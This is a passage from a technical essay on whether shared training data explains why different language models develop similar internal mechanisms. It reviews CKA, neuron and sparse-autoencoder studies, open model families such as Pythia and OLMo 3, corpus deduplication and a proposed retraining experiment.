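Open Future (2024), a digital-policy think tank, replied that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket justification for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. It argued that researchers need data transparency to interpret models and reproduce results. The detailed summaries from open-model developers show that the form is workable, but a company with a valuable filter might still be harmed commercially by filling it in. Apertus, for example, relies on public datasets and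 had no crawler of its own, according to Maynard, so its developers had less to protect.

Sketches such as Bloom filters and MinHash signatures seem to offer a compromise between releasing training data and keeping it closed, because they contain hashes instead of text. Marone and Van Durme point out that a company like OpenAI could publish a Bloom filter of its training data without releasing the data itself. They also warn that hashing offers limited protection when someone can guess the possible inputs. If a filter stored every overlapping passage, an attacker could start from a known passage and recover the rest of the document one token at a time. If it stored only consecutive, non-overlapping blocks, the attacker would have to guess the whole next block at once.

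Common Crawl makes guessing much easier because anyone can download the archive and compute the same hashes for every page. A full set of signatures would reveal which pages the developer kept. A rival could use those pages as examples to train a copy of the developer's quality filter, and a publisher could check for its own articles. Even a sample of one document in a thousand would provide about 3 million examples. Sketches can protect private text reasonably well but not the selection of public pages, which developers have most reason to hide.

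A developer could compare its corpus with an open one itself and publish only the result. Suppose OpenAI reported that its corpus contained 80% of DCLM-Baseline's documents, and Anthropic reported 70%. Between 50% and 70% of DCLM-Baseline would then be in both corpora. Neither company would have revealed any of its documents, and similar figures for FineWeb and a few other open corpora would cover more of the web. Outsiders would have to trust the numbers unless an auditor had access to the data. The EU's AI Office couldn't do this audit under its present rules, which let it check whether a developer's summary of its training data is complete but not whether a model trained on specific content.

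## Whether shared data explains similar mechanisms

Suppose a Llama model and an OLMo model both have a feature that responds to the quotation mark at the start of reported speech. They probably trained on many of the same news articles, but they also trained on different articles in the same style, learned by predicting the next token, and use the transformer architecture. Any of these similarities, alone or together, could have led both models to the same feature, so the shared articles aren't necessarily the explanation.

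### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| What the models share | The mechanism should survive | The mechanism should weaken or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A change of architecture or tokenizer | When the models train on separate samples of one corpus |
| Distribution of text | Training on separate samples of one corpus | When one model trains on a different kind of text |
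| Training task | A different kind of text | When one model learns another task, such as classifying documents |
| Architecture | A different corpus | When one model has a different design |
| Tokenizer | A different corpus or architecture | When the models split text into different tokens |

A feature for blog boilerplate depends on particular documents. A mechanism for subject-verb agreement depends on the kind of text. A model trained only on Chinese would have no use for it, because Chinese verbs don't change with their subjects. An induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This helps predict almost any text that repeats itself, so the training task is the natural explanation for the circuit. A feature for a particular word fragment may exist only because the tokenizer treats that fragment as a unit.

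Universality studies usually compare existing models, so they can easily vary the random seed, the architecture or the developer, but they can rarely vary the training text by a known amount. If a mechanism still appears when one of these factors changes, it doesn't depend on that factor, but any of the others could still be responsible.

### Varying the share of common documents

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much training data two models shared. They built pairs of training sets with a fixed share of data points in common, trained a model on each set, and measured how similar the two models' internal representations were. Their language models were small GPT-style models trained on Shakespeare or on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They also tested image models, and in separate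 experiments they varied how much of the training task two models shared.

They measured similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher runs the same inputs through both models and records each model's representation of every input as a list of numbers. After subtracting the average representation, let K_ij be the dot product of the first model's representations of inputs i and j, and let L_ij be the same for the second model. In its simplest form,

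CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if both models arrange the inputs in the same way relative to each other, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The models can have different numbers of neurons because the formula compares only relationships between inputs.

For the language models, Li, Vu and colleagues describe the relationship between data overlap and similarity as having a "positive slope and high R²". R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for. A high value means that similarity rises steadily with overlap, but it doesn't mean that similarity rises very much. The line has the form

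similarity = a + b · overlap

where a is the similarity of two models with no training documents in common. Suppose similarity rose in a perfectly straight line from 0.90 with no overlap to 0.92 with full overlap. R² would be 1, but shared documents would account for only about 2% of the final similarity. If it rose from 0.40 to 0.92, they would account for 57%. The first result would make document overlap a minor nuisance for universality studies and the second would make it a serious problem, yet a positive slope with a high R² fits both.

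*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, the version of the work presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is more cautious. It reports clear evidence for image and language classification but "weaker trends in language generation experiments". The language generation result matters more here because interpretability researchers mostly compare models that generate text.

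These experiments are hard to extend to web corpora. Two sets of TinyStories with no story in common still contain the same kind of story, so varying the overlap tests the effect of shared documents while the distribution of text stays fixed. C4 and DCLM differ in vocabulary, formatting and mix of topics as well as in their documents, so the slope from TinyStories can't predict the effect of changing all of these together.

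The models also differ in how often they repeat their training data. Shakespeare's complete works run to less than a million words, so a model trained on them usually processes the same lines many times. A model trained on trillions of tokens of web text processes most pages only a few times. I therefore expect an individual shared document to have a weaker effect on a web-scale model, although pages with thousands of copies could be an exception.

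If the relationship stayed linear at web scale, b would also determine how accurately researchers need to measure overlap. DCLM's measured overlap with FineWeb-Edu-score-2 is 13%, while the overlap expected by chance is 27%. Using one figure instead of the other changes the predicted similarity by less than 0.003 if b = 0.02, but by about 0.07 if b = 0.52, which is larger than some of the differences that universality studies report.

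CKA is also an imprecise measure of whether two models have the same mechanisms. Suppose two models represent four sentences, two about bridges and two about cooking, and both separate the sentences by topic. The first model also separates questions from statements, while the second instead separates the sentences by a property unrelated to topic or question form. If each model represents topic twice as strongly as its other property, their CKA is 16/17, or 0.94, even though each model lacks one of the two properties that the other represents.

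*Dogs aren't Cars* describes this problem in image models. When the test images span many categories, the differences between categories dominate CKA, which then measures whether both models can do the task more than whether they do it the same way. The lowest-capacity models aligned most closely. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the differences between broad categories and exposed the models' disagreement within a category. Test texts that cover news, recipes and computer code could easily have the same effect on a comparison of language models.

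### Similarity without shared documents

Language models can become similar without any shared documents. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French develop similar sentence representations, even though their training sets can share very few passages beyond stray quotations and foreign-language text.

This is good evidence against the view that similar representations require the same pages. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since the models have the same architecture and training task. Their text is also similar in content, because people writing in English, Chinese and French describe many of the same events and objects, and some articles are translations of others. Methods that match addresses, documents or n-grams would not count a translated article as shared text, but a model could learn much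 the same facts from it.

Similar sentence representations are also a weaker result than a shared mechanism. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of universality. Two models may produce the same outputs (functional), compute them by the same steps (algorithmic), represent the same information (representational), or have individual components with the same specialised job (implementation). The BERT result and CKA both concern representational universality. An English model and a Chinese model could both place sentences about floods close together while using quite different mechanisms for grammar.

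The training task probably explains some of the similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested whether image models that were similar on one set of test images were also similar on others. The similarities carried over better for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, than for models trained to classify images or to match images with text. This supports the task explanation only indirectly, because it concerns how stable the similarities are, not how high they are. It also means that relying on one set of test inputs is risky, since the similarities found there may not hold on another.

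In theory, two language models trained on the same task can make nearly identical predictions and still represent their inputs very differently. If their representations are similar, something besides the task, such as the architecture or the way training proceeds, must be part of the reason.

### Different neurons and features from the same data

Two models trained on the same corpus differ greatly in their individual neurons, so shared training data alone is not enough to produce the same mechanisms at that level.

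Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They chose these conditions as the most favourable ones for finding universal neurons. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activity was most strongly correlated with it over 100 million tokens. Searching through thousands of neurons always turns up some correlation, so they subtracted the best correlation available from random mixtures of neurons:

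excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.26% for Pythia-160M and 4.16% for GPT-2 small.

Training on the same documents is therefore not enough to make two models learn the same neurons, even when they also share a text distribution, task, architecture and tokenizer, as these models did. A shared corpus could still be necessary for the universal neurons, which do recur, even if most neurons differ between models.

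The examples that Gurnee and colleagues give probably have different causes. One group of neurons tracks a token's position in the text, which a transformer could learn from almost any corpus. Another neuron responds when the previous token contains a comma, which requires only punctuated text. A third is active in medical text such as abstracts of research papers, and a model is unlikely to develop it without a fair amount of medical writing. A model trained on a corpus without medical text should therefore lack the medical neuron but still have the position neurons.

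The low percentages may also reflect the choice of neurons as the unit of comparison. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a model can spread one concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activity vector x, it calculates

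x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and nearly all the f values are zero.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model and text can learn different features, depending on their random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' detecting directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their reconstructing directions did too. They found that 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

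Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the model's mechanisms were identical and only the description of them changed. The result is therefore not evidence that models trained on the same data learn different mechanisms. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them were missing from the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

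Not finding a feature in a second model is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The amount of disagreement also depends on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs, which limit each input to a fixed number of active features, varied more between seeds than SAEs trained with an older penalty. Earlier work that used the older type with smaller dictionaries found that more than 90% of features were shared. Any comparison of two models needs a baseline that compares two SAEs trained on the same model.

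### What the universality studies held constant

Each comparison below changes a different set of conditions.

| Models compared | Training text | Task | Architecture | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 models with different seeds | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | Same corpus, different order | Same | Same | Same |
| Pythia and Mamba | Same corpus | Same | Different | Same |
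| Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 | Unknown overlap | Same | Related transformer designs | Different |

The two Pythia comparisons come from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*. They asked whether findings about transformers also hold for Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. They mainly compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. They confirm that both models were trained on The Pile and use the same tokenizer.

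Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens of OpenWebText. They then repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model in place of Mamba, and finally with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

| Comparison with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
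|---|---|
| New SAEs, same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| New SAEs, Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| New SAEs, Mamba model | 0.74 |

The correlation falls 0.19 short of a perfect 1 even when the model is the same. Changing the model's seed adds 0.05 to that gap, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02. The last figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search for the best match covered twice as many features. Even so, the result is good evidence that a shared architecture isn't the main reason these features match.

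Wang and colleagues list the data distribution among the variables that could affect a model's features, but none of their comparisons changed it, so their results are no evidence about the effect of shared data. If the features of a Mamba model trained on other text had an average correlation of 0.73 with Pythia's, the corpus would matter very little. An average of 0.5 would mean that most of the apparent universality depends on The Pile or text like it.

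The shared tokenizer also matters. More than 30% of Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but the pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features for individual tokens, such as a suffix, a digit or a punctuation mark. Two models that divide text in the same way can match such features exactly. Matches between more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features, such as one for a legal argument or a change of mood, would be more impressive examples of universality, but the evidence for them is weaker.

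Wang and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba with a structure much like the one in transformers. However, Mamba tends to write information about a token into its running state one position late, through a component that mixes neighbouring tokens. This looks like weak universality, in which models share an algorithm but encode it differently. The architecture evidently shaped the encoding. Repetition in the corpus could still have contributed to the algorithm, since The Pile contains some sources more than once and much repetitive code, but any large natural corpus probably contains repetition.

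SharedSAE varies more conditions at once by comparing four model families that come from different developers and have different tokenizers. A common tokenizer therefore can't explain the features they share. To compare the models, Ognev and colleagues cut each text into short spans that end at the same point for every tokenizer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for the shared dictionary.

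The training procedure also rewards the models for agreeing. For each span, all four models have to use the same selection of features. In half of the training steps they choose it jointly, and in the other half one model picked at random chooses for all of them. Leaving out a small technical term, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = average error in rebuilding each model from its own features + average error in rebuilding each model from another model's features

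The second term pushes a feature to mean the same thing in every model. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages two of their three measures of sharing: which features the models choose and how strongly they activate them. Training doesn't directly reward the third, which is whether features fit the same verbal description.

The features still have to reconstruct each model's activity, so training can't force agreement that the activity doesn't support. When the 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. The correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as when the team trained separate SAEs and matched their features afterwards. The separate SAEs probably understate the similarity, since two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. SharedSAE may overstate it, so the true level is likely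 somewhere in between.

A further test reduces the circularity. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three model families, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, this explained 97.9% as much variance as a dictionary made for the fourth model. The shared dictionary also worked as well for Hunyuan-1.8B, a Tencent model released after the team had trained the dictionary, as one made for that model. The features could not adapt to the new model, but its encoder still learned to reproduce the earlier models' feature choices, so some pressure to agree remains.

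None of this separates shared data from the other explanations. Only OLMo-2's corpus is public, so nobody can measure the overlap for any of the six pairs of models. Features taken from Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 explain 73.8%, 73.8% and 73.6% of the variance in OLMo-2. These nearly equal reconstruction scores could mean that document overlap has little effect, that all three models have about the same overlap with OLMo-2, or that the training procedure smoothed out the differences.

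Ognev and colleagues also report measuring "corpus dependence". They fitted the dictionary on FineWeb-Edu and found that its features were shared about as well on Wikipedia, which they had not used to fit it. This tests whether the result depends on the text used to study the models, but not whether it depends on the models' training text, which was the same in both evaluations.

The evidence is also weaker for shared mechanisms than for shared features. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each labelled feature was tied to particular inputs and outputs. Between models, these scores had an average correlation of 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs, so two models can respond to the same concept but use it somewhat differently. The team fairly describes this as partial alignment, and a shared dictionary should not be treated as a set of shared circuits.

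### Why convergence can be useful whatever its cause

Neither *SharedSAE* nor *Towards Universality* claims that models would converge whatever text they learned from. Ognev and colleagues want to avoid training and labelling a new dictionary for every model. In one check, they found that a single label, written without knowing which model the examples came from, fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 features tested. If a developer can reuse a label on the next model, that saves work whether the models are similar because of Common Crawl or because of a more general law of learning.

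Gurnee and colleagues argue that if the universality hypothesis is largely true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it when they study a new model. If every model were different, researchers would do better to spend their time on automated tools than on studying one circuit in detail. A table that covered only models trained on ordinary web text would still cover most of the models people use.

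In image models, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* found that more similar models were more vulnerable to transferable adversarial attacks, in which an input designed to fool one model also fools another. A company that uses a second model to check the first has reason to worry about their similarity, even if shared data explains all of it.

Similarities between two models need explaining even when their training data is identical. Most GPT-2 neurons don't recur between seeds, so the few that do are a real regularity. So are features that appear in both a transformer and Mamba. The shared data doesn't explain why training produced these features and not others.

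Why models share a mechanism matters when someone extends the result to a model with different training data. Suppose a safety team uses a feature for deceptive language that it has found in four models trained mostly on web pages. If the feature comes from the task or from language in general, the team can reasonably expect to find it in a model trained mainly on synthetic text or licensed books, but if it comes from the kind of writing found on web forums, it may be absent or represent something slightly different. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that mechanisms common across models are likely to be more fundamental, but that inference is much weaker if the models were trained on the same source material.

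### Claims that closed data leaves untestable

Researchers can test some universality claims without knowing anything about the training data, because those claims are about the finished models. To test whether Qwen3 and Gemma-3 share a mechanism, anyone with their parameters can check whether both have a particular feature, whether it responds to the same inputs, and whether changing it has the same effect on the output.

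Closed training data makes it hard to support claims about the conditions under which models converge. To show that two models learn the same mechanism despite having few documents in common, a researcher needs an upper limit on their overlap, but developers' disclosures don't rule out an overlap close to 100% for a pair of closed models. Showing that similarity increases with overlap requires several pairs with known overlaps. Showing that any capable model learns a mechanism, whatever its training text, requires models whose text is known to differ in kind. Adding a closed model from another company doesn't meet any of these requirements.

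It is tempting to treat four model families as four independent pieces of evidence. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what such evidence is worth when the observations are related:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their results that comes from common causes. For four models, the effective number is 4 if ρ is 0, 1.6 if ρ is 0.5, and 1 if ρ is 1. ρ depends on how much the documents affect the mechanism as well as on document overlap. When the training data is closed, researchers know neither the overlap nor ρ.

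The strongest universality claim, that every capable model learns a given mechanism, is easier to refute than to confirm. One capable model that lacks the mechanism would disprove it, even if nobody knows what that model was trained on. But absence is hard to establish, because an SAE trained with a different random seed might have found the mechanism. A researcher would need to search with several SAEs or test directly whether the model can do the same job without the mechanism.

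The claim that similar training data leads to similar mechanisms is hard to refute with closed models, because if two models have different mechanisms, its defenders can say that the training data differed too. Researchers could partly check this reply by estimating each model's training mixture from the text it generates. Testing the claim by removing shared documents and retraining requires a corpus that researchers can edit.

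## What fully open models allow researchers to test

A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can measure how much of it two models share and train new models without the shared part. These releases vary in how much of the training they cover and how closely the published text matches the text actually used.

### Fully open families in late 2026

The table lists four families with published pretraining data.

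| Family | Developer | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | The Pile: 22 sources, including Common Crawl |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | 7 and 32 billion | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion | Dolma 3 Mix: 76% Common Crawl web pages |
| Olmicro | Ai2 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5.1 trillion | Text published with the models |
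| K2-Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion | Web text and about 10 trillion synthetic tokens |

Pythia dates from 2023, and its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes a newer family modeled on the same plan as Pythia, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and five model sizes that share one recipe. OLMo 3 is a transformer, while four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, so a mechanism found in both doesn't depend on the transformer design.

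*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, four of which trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. Two pairs of models processed identical batches. Three of the models use the depth, width and attention-head settings of Qwen3 models. K2-Horizon 7B and Qwen3-8B therefore have much the same shape but different training data, so comparing them helps separate the effects of shape from those of data.

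Researchers should check that the training data promised with a release is available. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon* on 4 September, a day after the models came out, that the promised data was still missing. The developers now link to 21.6 TB of it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also lists Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and K2-V2, the predecessor of K2-Horizon, as fully open. The Apertus and K2-V2 models it tests each have 70 billion parameters. In March 2026, Ai2 added OLMo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and an open recipe, but researchers would need to check that its release includes all 11.2 trillion training tokens before using it in an overlap study.

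### The published corpus and the text a model saw

Pythia's release gives the most exact record of training data. It provides the tokenized training text as 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences each. If a mechanism appears between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, a researcher can look through the roughly 1 billion tokens the model processed in between.

For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published a pool of 9.3 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix they drew from it for training. The mix leaves out at least two-thirds of the pool's web documents and repeats others. FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages, has 34 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the mix, so each page appears about 4.5 times on average. Measuring overlap with the pool would count billions of pages that OLMo 3 never trained on and give the repeated ones too little weight.

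Even the mix is a reconstruction. It represents all the tokens used in training, but it includes every document from which the model saw at least one token. The two model sizes also used different amounts of text. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links the 32-billion-parameter model to a 5.5-trillion-token dataset, while the table of sources in *Olmo 3* describes one of 5.9 trillion tokens.

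Pretraining is also only the first stage. OLMo 3 then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and general knowledge, including instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. It trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues ran the middle stage twice in parallel and merged the results, so the final model has no single training order. Ai2 has published the data for these stages and for the later training that turns the base model into an assistant.

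A study of web overlap should compare checkpoints from the end of pretraining. Otherwise, two models could share a mechanism because both later trained on the same reasoning examples. Such checkpoints are available, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from all three stages of OLMo 3's base training and from Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo 2.

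Synthetic text makes overlap harder to define. Some of K2-Horizon's datasets contain rewritten text, and a rewritten page can keep the facts of the original while sharing few n-grams with it. The K2-Horizon team says others can regenerate the data for the later stages with its published pipelines. A language model running such a pipeline will usually write something different each time, so regenerated text is a poor substitute for the original when counting shared passages.

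### How Ai2 built Dolma 3

The web part of Dolma 3 comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024.

| Step | Removed | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | – | 252.6 |
| Filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 84.6% of documents | 38.8 |
| Exact duplicates | 67% of documents | 12.8 |
| Near-duplicates | 23% of documents | 9.8 |
| Repeated passages | 14% of the text | 9.7 |

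Exact matching removed two-thirds of the documents in Ai2's snapshots, although it finds almost no overlap between C4 and OSCAR. The difference probably comes from text extraction. Ai2 extracted the text of every snapshot with resiliparse, so an unchanged page would usually produce the same text each time.

To find near-duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues split the documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each. They then compared every pair within each cluster by Jaccard similarity and kept the most recently crawled document. As in DCLM, copies that fell in different parts could have survived. The search for repeated passages has the same limitation because it ran separately on 57 parts. This search kept at least one copy of each passage and also deleted short stretches of text between repeated ones.

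Soldaini and colleagues deduplicated the first Dolma corpus in a different order. They first removed repeated web addresses, which cut 53.2% of documents. Exact text matching then removed 14.9% of the rest, and a last step removed 18.7% of paragraphs. That pipeline kept only one version of a page that changed between crawls, while Dolma 3's can keep several if they differ enough. The training data for two generations of OLMo can therefore contain different versions of the same page, or different numbers of copies.

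After removing duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels. They trained small models on different mixtures to decide how much of each topic to use, and repeated pages from the higher quality levels more often. They trained their quality classifier on the same two main sources of good examples that the DCLM team used, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. They also reused text that team had extracted. OLMo 3 and a model trained on DCLM-Baseline would therefore be a poor choice for a test that needs independent corpora.

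The academic PDFs in Dolma 3 are more useful for such a test because Ai2 collected them with its own crawler. Ai2 gathered 238 million PDFs and kept 108 million after removing duplicates, private information and low-quality text. The remaining PDFs supply 805 billion tokens, or 13.6% of the training mix. A researcher could use them to check whether a mechanism depends on how Common Crawl selects pages, though academic papers also differ from ordinary web pages in style and subject.

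### Tracing answers back to training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, uses an infini-gram index to search OLMo's training data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. A match proves that a passage was in the training data, but the model might have given the same answer without it. An answer that rewords material from several pages may have no long match. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement therefore overstates what matching can do when it promises "full traceability back to training data".

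The same kind of search could help test universality claims. A researcher could check whether the passages that most strongly activate a shared feature occur in both corpora. If most do, the feature would be a good candidate for a retraining experiment.

According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, Glenn Matlin and a co-author at Georgia Tech traced OLMo's social reasoning back to its training data and found that dialogue-heavy writing about personal relationships had an outsized influence. If this holds for other models, two corpora with no novels or forum threads in common could still teach the same social reasoning, provided both had enough dialogue.

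### Did leaked passages distort the reading-time results?

Open data has already let researchers test a similar suspicion about shared text. Psycholinguists use language models to predict how long people spend reading each word. They calculate the word's surprisal, which is high when the model finds the word unlikely:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal from larger models predicts human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. One suggested explanation was that the test passages had leaked into the training data. Larger models might then have memorised more of them, which would make their surprisal too low.

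Byung-Doh Oh, Hongao Zhu and William Schuler tested this explanation in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*. They searched Pythia's 300 billion training tokens and OpenWebText, a reproduction of GPT-2's training data, for 158 passages from five reading-time datasets. The passages came from newspaper editorials, chapters of an Agatha Christie novel and three collections of shorter texts.

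For each token in a test passage, their index, a compacted directed acyclic word graph, gives the length of the longest sequence ending at that token that also appears in the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains only "the bridge is closed until May" and the test passage is "our bridge is closed today". Counting words instead of tokens, the lengths are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, so the longest match is "bridge is closed".

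To judge whether a match could be a coincidence, Oh and colleagues estimated the probability p of each sequence with a simple model of five-word sequences. In a corpus of n words, the chance that it occurs at least once is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

A match counted as suspicious if this chance was below 5%. Only the Provo dataset, which has 55 short passages, had passages that appeared in full in both corpora, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times. In the other datasets, the longest match was short compared with the passage. Matches of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice.

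Oh and colleagues then trained new models on text with almost no leakage. They divided Pythia's batches into 143 chunks and found 18 that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any test passage. They trained models of 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on ten of these chunks, about 21 billion tokens in total. The larger models still predicted reading times worse on all five datasets.

Training the finished models on the reading passages themselves, as a test of severe leakage, made their fit to reading times worse, especially for the larger models. Leakage can therefore exaggerate the tendency of larger models to fit less well, but the tendency exists without it.

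For small models, this is strong evidence against leakage as the cause. The evidence is less direct for the larger Pythia and GPT-2 models, because Oh and colleagues measured low overlap but did not retrain models of that size. Their search would also miss paraphrases, and OpenWebText may differ from GPT-2's real training data.

The retraining method is a good starting point for universality research. Pythia's batches are random samples of The Pile, so choosing whole chunks should have removed the leaked passages without greatly changing the kind of text the models learned from.

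### Testing a universality claim step by step

One claim discussed earlier is that different language models all learn a feature for a quotation mark that opens reported speech. OLMo 3 7B and a Pythia model of similar size would be a reasonable pair for testing it, since they have different developers, tokenizers and corpora.

The researcher would first measure containment in both directions with MinHash and an n-gram index, using Pythia's batches and the OLMo 3 mix rather than the larger collections behind them. Pythia's training text is about 5% as long as OLMo 3's, so, ignoring repeated text, at most about 5% of OLMo 3's tokens can be in Pythia's data, even if all of Pythia's tokens are in OLMo 3's.

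This feature depends mostly on news and fiction, so overall containment could be misleading. If the two corpora shared 10% of all their text but 80% of their news articles, the 80% would be more relevant. The researcher should also measure overlap among documents that contain reported speech.

Next, the researcher would look for the feature in both models, using articles published after 2024, which neither model saw in pretraining. Each model needs at least two sparse autoencoders with different random seeds, because a single one can miss a feature. A measure that Ognev and colleagues used for SharedSAE shows how evenly two models use a feature in a shared dictionary:

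N_eff = (n₁ + n₂)² / (n₁² + n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens on which the first and second models use the feature. N_eff is 2 if both use it equally often and 1 if only one uses it. With 900 uses in one model and 100 in the other, it is about 1.2. Two models could use a feature equally often on different tokens, so the researcher should also compare the tokens. The researcher could then switch the feature off in each model to see whether it affects the same predictions in both, such as the verb "said" after the closing quotation mark.

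If both models have the feature, the remaining question is whether shared text explains it. To answer that, the researcher would train pairs of small models on text with known overlap. Ai2 offers a 150-billion-token sample of Dolma 3 for experiments, which includes 121 billion tokens of web pages and 20 billion from PDFs. The researcher could draw training sets of 20 billion tokens for four comparisons:

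- Both models train on the same web documents, in a different order and with different random seeds.
- Half of each model's web documents are also in the other's training set.
- The models train on separate sets of web documents.
- One model trains on web pages and the other on PDFs.

The sample repeats some documents, so splitting it at random into two sets can put copies of the same page in both. For a page that appears four times, the chance of this is 7 in 8. Researchers should therefore put all copies and near-duplicates of a page in the same set. They should also keep the architecture, tokenizer and number of training tokens the same throughout.

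This experiment would take fairly little compute. Ai2 trained its 275-million-parameter Olmicro model on 423 billion tokens in about a day on one eight-GPU machine. At that speed, training a model on 20 billion tokens would take a little over an hour. Training five pairs of models for each of the four comparisons, or 40 models in total, would take about two days, plus the time to train the sparse autoencoders.

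The table gives invented results for three possible outcomes. Each number is an average correlation between matching features. Two Pythia models with different seeds scored 0.76 on this measure.

| Training text | Shared documents matter | Kind of text matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same documents | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half shared | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Separate web documents | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
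| Web pages and PDFs | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

If the similarity between models falls as the share of documents they have in common falls, those documents help explain the similarity. The researcher could then use the slope of that relationship to estimate how much the overlap between Pythia and OLMo 3 contributes to their similarity. The estimate would be rough, since the slope may change with model size and the amount of training text.

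If the similarity falls only when one model trains on PDFs, the kind of text is the better explanation. This would count against the claim that any capable model learns the feature, but not against the narrower claim that models trained on similar text do. The similarity might also fall simply because academic papers contain little reported speech. The researcher could check this by adding news articles to the PDF set, using only articles that aren't in the other model's training data.

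If the similarity stays the same in all four comparisons, the training task, architecture or tokenizer is a more likely cause than shared text. If the similarity is low even when both models train on the same documents, the test is inconclusive, because the models may not reliably learn the feature or the method may not reliably detect it.

Small differences could also be noise. If similarity scores vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.02, researchers using five pairs per comparison can measure a difference to within about 0.03. They could detect the large drops in the table but not an effect of 0.01.

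Published work covers parts of this design. Li, Vu and colleagues varied the overlap between training sets, Kim and colleagues used separate samples of one corpus, and Oh and colleagues retrained without particular passages. None of these studies links a mechanism in two large open model families to controlled retraining.

### Limits of the open families

Researchers can compare only ten pairs of developers among EleutherAI, Ai2, the Institute of Foundation Models, Stanford and the Swiss AI Initiative. The pairs aren't independent, since each developer appears in four of them and their corpora often share sources. Common Crawl, for example, supplies most of OLMo 3's data and part of Pythia's.

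Synthetic data may also connect corpora that have no passages in common, because text that two teams generate with the same model can share that model's patterns. If the model's training data is closed, outside researchers can't trace where those patterns came from.

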